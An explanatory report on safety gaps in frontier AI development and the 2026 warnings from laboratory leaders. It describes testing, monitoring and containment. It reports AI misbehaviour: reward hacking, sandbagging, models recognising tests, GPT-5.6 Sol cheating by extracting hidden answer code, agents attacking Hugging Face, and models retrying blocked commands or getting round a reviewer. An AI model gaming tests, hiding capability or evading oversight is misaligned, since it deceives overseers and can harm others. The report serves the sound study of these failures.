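# Safety gaps in frontier AI development and the warnings of global risk that laboratory leaders base on them

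## How frontier AI is developed and checked, and what a safety gap is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People in the field call these companies frontier developers or laboratories.

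In 2026 the heads of several AI laboratories said publicly that their ability to test, monitor and contain their own systems was falling behind what those systems can do, and that this could endanger the whole world. A safety gap is the difference between the safety work a system needs and what its developer can do or has done. How much a gap matters depends a good deal on when it occurs in a model's development, because each stage has its own checks and some come too late to undo much.

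### One model, from raw data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, building a usable system around the model, release, and monitoring after release. In practice the stages overlap.

To build a new model, a laboratory's staff and contractors first collect a huge amount of text, images and code, much of it from the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. Staff can make the first safety check at this stage by removing dangerous material before the model processes it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from learning about biological threats. Outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a company filters, because companies usually limit what they disclose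 about training data.

The next stage is pre-training, in which an algorithm runs the data through the model and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next word. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in what to help with and what to refuse. Developers cannot reliably forecast what it will be able to do, and some capabilities surprise even people who know every detail of the training setup. Pre-training therefore has no real safety check of its own. Developers can test partly trained versions, but they can detect a dangerous ability only once the model has it.

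In post-training, the laboratory turns the base model into something people can use. Staff may fine-tune it on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring process rewards the outputs developers want more of. The score sometimes reflects human preferences, but for mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer directly. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps for signs of what a model is doing.

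Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, happens during reinforcement learning. Much of what can go wrong with alignment also happens then, because the score used in training captures only part of what its designers want. For example, a model that earns points whenever its software passes a set of tests may end up writing code that passes the tests but is otherwise useless. This is called reward hacking, and it is one way a model can become misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers ordinarily guard against this by repeatedly training and testing the model until the results meet their specification, but this helps less if the tests miss the same problems as the score.

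A newer check comes before the training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that his company now prepares safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise capability significantly, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to run under specified conditions. Altman presented the earlier timing as a change of emphasis from previous safety plans, which had concentrated on finished models shortly before release. A safety case prepared before the run must rely on evidence from older models because the new model does not exist yet.

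Employees may start using the new model well before the public can. By then engineers have usually connected it to tools such as a web browser and a memory, which makes it an agent, meaning a model that takes many steps towards a task with little human direction. An agent used inside a laboratory can do damage even if it is never released. The two checks that should catch it there are monitoring, which tracks what the agent does, and containment, which keeps it within the computers, networks and permissions assigned to it. Containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Laboratory leaders worry most about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

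Outsiders know least about this stage. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, and that few outsiders understand how the companies safeguard them. In November 2026, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, some unreleased models were far more capable than those on sale, and researchers doubted they could reliably monitor these models. Such anonymous, second-hand accounts are weak evidence of how large the difference is, though there is much better evidence that one exists.

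Before release, a model goes through safety testing. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks whose scores allow comparison between models, while others test for a specific dangerous capability, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, a group of people or programs plays the adversary and searches for ways to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. Its results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions and access they have, and how many rounds of attack they try, so finding no problems does not show that the risk is low.

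Many developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, so that a worrying test result should trigger extra protection or a delay. They usually also publish a system card with each model, which reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. The amount of testing behind these documents varies. Of the seven companies covered by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. That count is more than a year old and covers only what companies chose to report. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, there was no established mechanism for anyone to validate, before release, a developer's own judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

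How a company releases a model is also a safety decision. It can begin with a small group of users, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and close the accounts of abusive users. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot then recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Monitoring and incident reports are the last check, but they mostly catch harm that has already begun, so preventing harm depends heavily on the earlier stages.

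### Who does the checking

Developers do most of the checking of frontier AI themselves. METR, an outside research nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do and investigates how they behave. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that in 2023 it introduced the idea of a safety framework, a set of rules that a company adopts for itself, and it lists twelve developers that have published one. Outside testers often have only limited access to the models they examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laboratories to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's, and he names METR as a possible one.

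The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. It also supplied part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, although the writing team had full discretion over the content.

Its American counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's arrangements for testing them before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An Associated Press story from November 2026, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth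 of the British institute's budget and a small fraction of the cost of developing one frontier model. The unit had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

American officials also cannot require developers to show them a model before releasing it. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump chose a voluntary partnership over an industry-wide mandate, and under it developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. Outside checks in the United States therefore depend heavily on the developer's consent.

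### What people mean by "gaps in AI safety"

No laboratory leader appears to have defined "safety gap", and the leaders who gave the best-known warnings tend to use other words. Amodei writes about slowing down so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In the post that Mint reported, Altman said that competition should never let capabilities "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

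People who assess the companies from outside use the word "gap" more often. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) used it to sum up two nonprofits' ratings of company plans. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the laboratories, wrote of "dangerous gaps" in their stated mechanisms. When a chief executive admits to safety gaps in a headline, the word may well be the headline writer's, so it is worth checking which shortfall the executive meant.

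There are at least three candidates. The division between them is an editorial one, and none of the people quoted here draws it.

People sometimes use "safety gap" to mean that capabilities are advancing faster than safety work as a whole. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference in Dublin in October 2026 that "the power of AI has moved faster than the safety for it", according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. This is the broadest use of the term and the hardest to test. Benchmarks measure capability, however imperfectly, but there is no common scale for comparing it with safety, so "faster" is partly a matter of judgement. This use also leads most directly to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

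In a second, much narrower use, "safety gap" means that a particular check is missing or does not work reliably. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino reported in *We can't trust them completely* (2026). Such a claim is specific enough to be true or false of a given company at a given time, but it concerns the stage of development that outsiders see least.

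The remaining use of "safety gap" refers to promises that developers do not keep in practice. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back" on pause commitments in version 3.0 of the company's safety framework, and to restore the credibility of its commitments. This example is borderline, because a company that rewrites a promise before it falls due has not strictly broken it. Still, anyone who relied on the earlier wording has less protection than they expected.

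Evidence for one of these complaints does not establish the others. If a company's promises were modest, it might keep them all while its safety work still fell behind its models. It might also break a promise about paperwork while its technical safeguards work. A missing safeguard at one laboratory, which engineers could perhaps install quickly, is weak evidence that safety research in general is falling behind.

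### The "evaluation gap"

The closest thing to a technical term is "evaluation gap", which Bengio and colleagues explain in their executive summary as meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In the chapter on capabilities, they emphasise that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, while in the chapter on risk management they discuss tests that fail to measure danger. Their glossary doesn't define the term, which is best read as a label for several problems that share a symptom. They give three reasons for the gap.

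Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Some models have also trained on the questions used to test them. Scores can also be too low, because in experiments models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

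Even a sound benchmark may predict little about how a model behaves with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

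Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way people will use a system or every way it might fail. Researchers have got around a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request, and no finite list of test questions covers all the phrasings users will think of.

Whether a test overstates or understates what a model can do in practice matters for the warnings of 2026. Overstatement may lead a developer to treat the model as more dangerous than it is, which mostly results in unnecessary caution, but understating a dangerous capability may lead the developer to release the model without safeguards it needed. Bengio and colleagues were concerned about understatement when they reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The evidence they surveyed dates from before December 2025, so it predates the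 models and incidents that prompted the laboratory leaders to speak.

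## What the heads of AI laboratories have said

Laboratory leaders were warning of global catastrophe years before the incidents of 2026. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify what might cause an extinction, what their companies were failing to do about it or what anyone should do next. This vagueness probably made it easier for people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign, but it left outsiders with little to check. In 2026 the same three men were much more specific, and some of what they said was about weaknesses in their own companies.

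### January to August 2026

The year's first long warning was Amodei's 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 26 January. Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with a population of 50 million, appearing around 2027. He then listed what a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile aims, terrorists might use them, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people out of work, and change on that scale would have side effects nobody could predict.

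The shortfall he described was mostly a lack of understanding. He wrote that training a model to follow instructions is "more an art than a science", and a flaw that arises in training may not show up in testing. One of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested. A misaligned model that can do this might behave well until the test is over.

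Amodei rejected the argument that powerful AI will inevitably turn on people, and he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively. For now, he wanted laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, limits on selling advanced chips to autocracies, and more research into steering models and looking inside them. He thought much stronger measures would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

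By June Amodei thought that evidence of the risks had started to arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that they "are clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier models could do to computer security. He added that biological risks might soon follow, with serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. His main concern this time was the slowness of governments, and he thought even the steps they had begun to take were at least a year behind the technology. He wanted them to regulate frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a power to block the release of a model that failed. He did not call for anything stricter, although he conceded that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear materials than aircraft.

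Altman had meanwhile called for new international institutions. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency and warned of the dangers of centralising AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that, in a Financial Times article at the start of July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set safety standards and give countries and companies that followed its rules access to the technology.

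Staff were also applying pressure. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the phrase two months later and linked to a website of that name. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money is some evidence that he meant his warning, but not that he was right.

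In August, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of other organisations in an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, they said defenders might have only months to strengthen their systems. But none of the chief executives had yet asked the industry to slow down.

### September to November 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is responsible for the company's research but doesn't run the company. Pachocki (2026) wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has counted mainly on reading the model's chain of thought to check whether its alignment methods work, and he reported that the company's own evaluations showed it could rely on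 this less and less. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there were shared minimum safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

In the same essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards this because he believes it is the only way to remain at the frontier, but added that he was not endorsing a great acceleration of research as "the right collective action".

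Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) suggest in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* that a new phase of the debate began that day. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Amodei wrote. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

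Altman replied in his own post: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that he also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He raised the same concern in his September post about safety cases.

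On 23 September both men addressed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei, speaking by video, called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today" and said it could be a risk to humanity if managed poorly. He named two dangers: terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He asked the Council for agreements to ban the use of AI to develop such weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

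Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as it had to so that every technology "that we release is actually safe". The Journal took its headline, *We will slow down as much as necessary*, from this promise, which is narrower than the headline suggests because it covers only released technology. A company could keep it while training and using a dangerous model internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

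Altman told the Council that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions that people could no longer understand or control. He said that safety techniques had to advance at least as fast as capabilities, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. He called the concentration of power a second major danger and argued that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

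According to Rai, Hassabis told a summit in Dublin in October that the recent AI hacking incidents were early warning shots and that major incidents could come as soon as 2027 if companies and governments did not improve their security. He wanted the industry to borrow security practices from biology and the nuclear sector, and proposed an international standards body to assess and certify powerful systems. Rai paraphrases almost all of this, so it is hard to tell how firmly Hassabis put it.

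In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment.

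| Speaker | Date | Shortfall named | Feared result | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others | May 2023 | None | Human extinction | Make the risk a global priority |
| Amodei | 26 January 2026 | Developers cannot reliably predict or test how models will behave | AI that acts against humanity; terrorism; seizure of power | Disclosure laws, chip export controls, research |
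| Amodei | June 2026 | Government policy is at least a year behind | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Compulsory outside testing; power to block a release |
| Pachocki | 6 September 2026 | Alignment is unsolved and chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening | AI that pursues its own objectives; concentrated power | Voluntary slowdowns, then enforced safety bars |
| Amodei | 12 September 2026 | Risk prevention is not keeping up with capabilities | Catastrophic attacks by misaligned agents | Embedded evaluators, then coordinated pacing |
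| Altman (posts) | September 2026 | Capabilities could get ahead of alignment and monitoring | Loss of human control | Pacing, earlier safety cases, embedded evaluators |
| Altman (UN) | 23 September 2026 | Institutions may be too slow to respond | Loss of control; concentrated power | International standards under democratic governments |
| Amodei (UN) | 23 September 2026 | Developers may lose the ability to control models | Biological attacks; a risk to humanity as a whole | Common tests, verification, incident reporting |
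| Hassabis | October 2026 | Security is too weak for coming agents | Major incidents from 2027 | International standards body and certification |
| Amodei | 30 November 2026 | Development is too fast to steer safely | Misuse; loss of control | Legislation, including a limit on self-improvement |

### A shared problem of speed

In September, Amodei, Altman and Pachocki all described the broadest kind of safety gap, in which capabilities advance faster than safety work as a whole. Some of the evidence fits this description better than the rest. The weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring fits it well, because Pachocki attributes it partly to models becoming more capable.

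The Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because better isolation might have prevented it without slowing the training of models. But Amodei is worried that the agents were willing to attack at all, since a stronger group with the same tendencies would be much harder to contain. The Indian Express reported that he also expects pacing to give laboratories time for greater "operational excellence", which presumably includes ordinary engineering. The extra time only helps if a company uses it for safety, though, and a company that neglected a safeguard for commercial reasons could keep neglecting it even if it developed models more slowly.

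The leaders also say that the whole industry shares these shortfalls. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and he cited less severe incidents at Anthropic. This is a useful rule for engineers, who shouldn't wait for their own disaster, but the leaders' statements are stronger evidence about their own companies than about others. Pachocki knows how well monitoring works at OpenAI, whereas his claim that no laboratory has solved it must rest partly on what others publish or say. Describing the problem as collective also makes it easier to argue that no company can fix it alone, which may be true but is convenient for all of them.

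The essays differ most on whether the problem can be solved with time. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models.

Pachocki is less confident. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI". He also says that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally come with progress in AI itself. Reading a model's chain of thought, for example, became possible only once models reasoned in words. If he is right, slowing capabilities would also slow some safety research, and an extra year would help less than Amodei hopes. It could still help, because researchers have plenty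 of unfinished work on existing models.

Both men weigh the danger against large benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, more people die with each month of delay, which helps explain why he asks for a slower pace but opposes a halt. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to continue quickly is defence, because he expects that only powerful, well-aligned AI will be able to protect computer systems from other AI.

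The heads of laboratories also cite China as a reason not to stop. In June Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. In September he asked for slower progress that would still leave the United States in the lead, backed by restrictions on chips and better protection against the theft of models.

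American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an account of Amodei's November essay in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to his plan. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless Chinese developers slowed as well or the chip restrictions held them back by about as much. Amodei is relying on both to some degree, though he controls neither.

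### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023, and what changed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is compatible with his signing the extinction statement in May 2023, since he could believe that later models might threaten humanity and still think there was little to learn from the existing ones.

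In January 2026, Amodei had raised a different objection. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because the method for building powerful AI is so simple that others would follow it almost as fast. He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

The 2023 objection plausibly no longer applies, since models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. The January objection still applies, because faster progress and a misbehaving group of agents are reasons to want a slowdown but do not obviously make one easier to arrange. Faster progress may even make it harder, because falling behind would be a bigger disadvantage. Amodei responds by breaking the problem into parts. Companies in democracies would coordinate with government help, chip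 restrictions would slow China's progress, and diplomats would seek whatever wider agreement they could verify.

Much of this was already in Amodei's January essay, so his policy changed less than his language did between January and September. The essay described "a slight moderation" in which democracies gain a lead of a few years from chip restrictions and use part of it to build AI more carefully, under a common legal framework. In September he added the embedded evaluators and an explicit appeal to slow down, and gave more weight to an agreement with authoritarian governments.

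He had also warned about recursive self-improvement before the summer, writing in January that the feedback loop had already started and might be only one or two years from the point where AI builds its successor without people. In September he reported the loop's speed as new. The Hugging Face attack added the kind of concrete evidence that he had said in January would justify stronger measures. Someone who found the January essay too relaxed could fairly reply that a company shouldn't need an actual attack before it changes its mind.

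### Where the leaders differ

Altman emphasizes the danger that a few people will control very powerful AI more than Amodei does. He told the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the technology's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026).

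Worry about concentrated power conflicts with some of the remedies for loss of control. Expensive tests and limits on who may train a frontier model could leave fewer people in control of the technology, while wide access makes misuse harder to prevent. Amodei also worried in January that a dictator or a rogue company might seize power with AI, and in June he wrote that he doubted AI could "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He and Altman differ in emphasis. At the UN, Amodei paired loss of control with biological weapons, while Altman paired it with concentrated power.

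They also differ over how much people should hand over to AI. Altman told the Council that there are many things AI "cannot and should not automate", and that people must stay at the centre of decisions. OpenAI nevertheless plans to build an automated AI researcher. Pachocki wants to use it on the alignment problem while finding ways to keep people involved in improvement, but he does not specify which decisions people would still make.

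Amodei took a firmer position, calling full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker. His proposed law might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. However, Anthropic does want Claude to use its own judgement in unfamiliar situations, so it trains the model on broad principles and values instead of a long list of rules.

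A smaller disagreement, perhaps only a verbal one, concerns how much risk is tolerable. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out building frontier models unless the risk were zero. In the same speech he said that the industry must not accept "too much technological risk", which implies that it may accept some. Amodei wrote in November that choices by developers and governments could make the risks very small but never zero. Neither man said how small a risk would be acceptable.

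Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the call to slow down. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported that month. On this view, each company can hold back a model when it sees a problem, and nobody needs to coordinate. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that companies sometimes do this, but it also shows the limits of the approach. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company acting alone can delay only briefly before its rivals overtake it. Amodei concluded that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

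Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied to the September essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India pointed out that this reply does not commit him to any particular policy. According to Rai, Musk suggested on a podcast that month that the major developers test one another's models before release. The testers would have no stake in a model's success, but as competitors they would have an obvious interest in its failure.

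## Evaluation: why passing a safety test proves less than it did

Developers use evaluations to support two different safety claims. The first is that a model can't cause some serious harm, in which case its tendencies and its users' intentions hardly matter. If the model can cause the harm, developers have to argue that it won't, which is a claim about behaviour and is harder to establish.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple behaviour test of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Each run begins just after a second AI model, the reviewer, has refused to let Astra run a command. Astra passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries the command or tries to get round the reviewer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra failed none. OpenAI built the test after it finished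 training Astra, so the test cannot have been part of Astra's training.

This is decent evidence that Astra respects refusals, but only because a model that often ignored them would probably have failed at least once. Every safety test relies on a similar assumption that an unsafe model would probably fail it. That assumption is wrong if the test is too easy, the model cheats, the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, or the testers have too little time and access to find the problem.

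### Tests that are too short

METR measures how much an AI agent can do on its own by estimating its "time horizon". According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, although it usually finishes them several times faster.

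To locate that point, METR needs long tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it is running out of them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Even the larger collection was barely enough by May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With so few tasks of that length, a fault in one or two could change the result greatly.

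Measurements lower in the range are also rough. In another January note, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. Horizons vary even more with the kind of work. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for computer tasks that require vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.

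METR can still report that a model manages tasks of at least 16 hours, but it cannot get an upper limit from its current tasks. For a safety claim, this is a bigger problem than measurement error, because a developer needs an upper limit to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

OpenAI has a similar problem with biology. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat, and Astra exceeded the warning level on three. OpenAI is considering retiring two of these because they may have become too easy. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions with a warning level of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI used the higher figure and kept its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution. This is sensible when a test no longer works well, but the safety claim then depends on the safeguards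 and the model's behaviour.

### Cheating on the test

Reward hacking is also a problem in evaluations. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this model's estimated time horizon depended greatly on whether they were counted that way.

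| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards the attempt) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

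METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but most people don't imagine this kind of evidence when they hear that an outside organisation has tested a model.

Some newer models seem to cheat much less. The startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A low rate may mean that the developer has fixed the problem or that the model has learned when not to cheat.

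There is some evidence of this for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models that did well in Gray Swan's tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

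### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness dates back to at least 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked, without prompting, that an out-of-place statement in an information-retrieval task was probably a test, according to *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Models now comment on being tested much more often. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such comments had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin,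 2026).

The claim that Astra recognised about half its tests comes from Apollo's results in the system card, which cover six test environments. In 50.6% of samples at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI had Astra continue real programming tasks from its own staff, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of them. Both measures would miss any recognition that the model did not write down.

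The problem is likely to grow as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company tests its models and where each method falls short. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), more capable models are better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep rebuilding their tests to make them as convincing as before.

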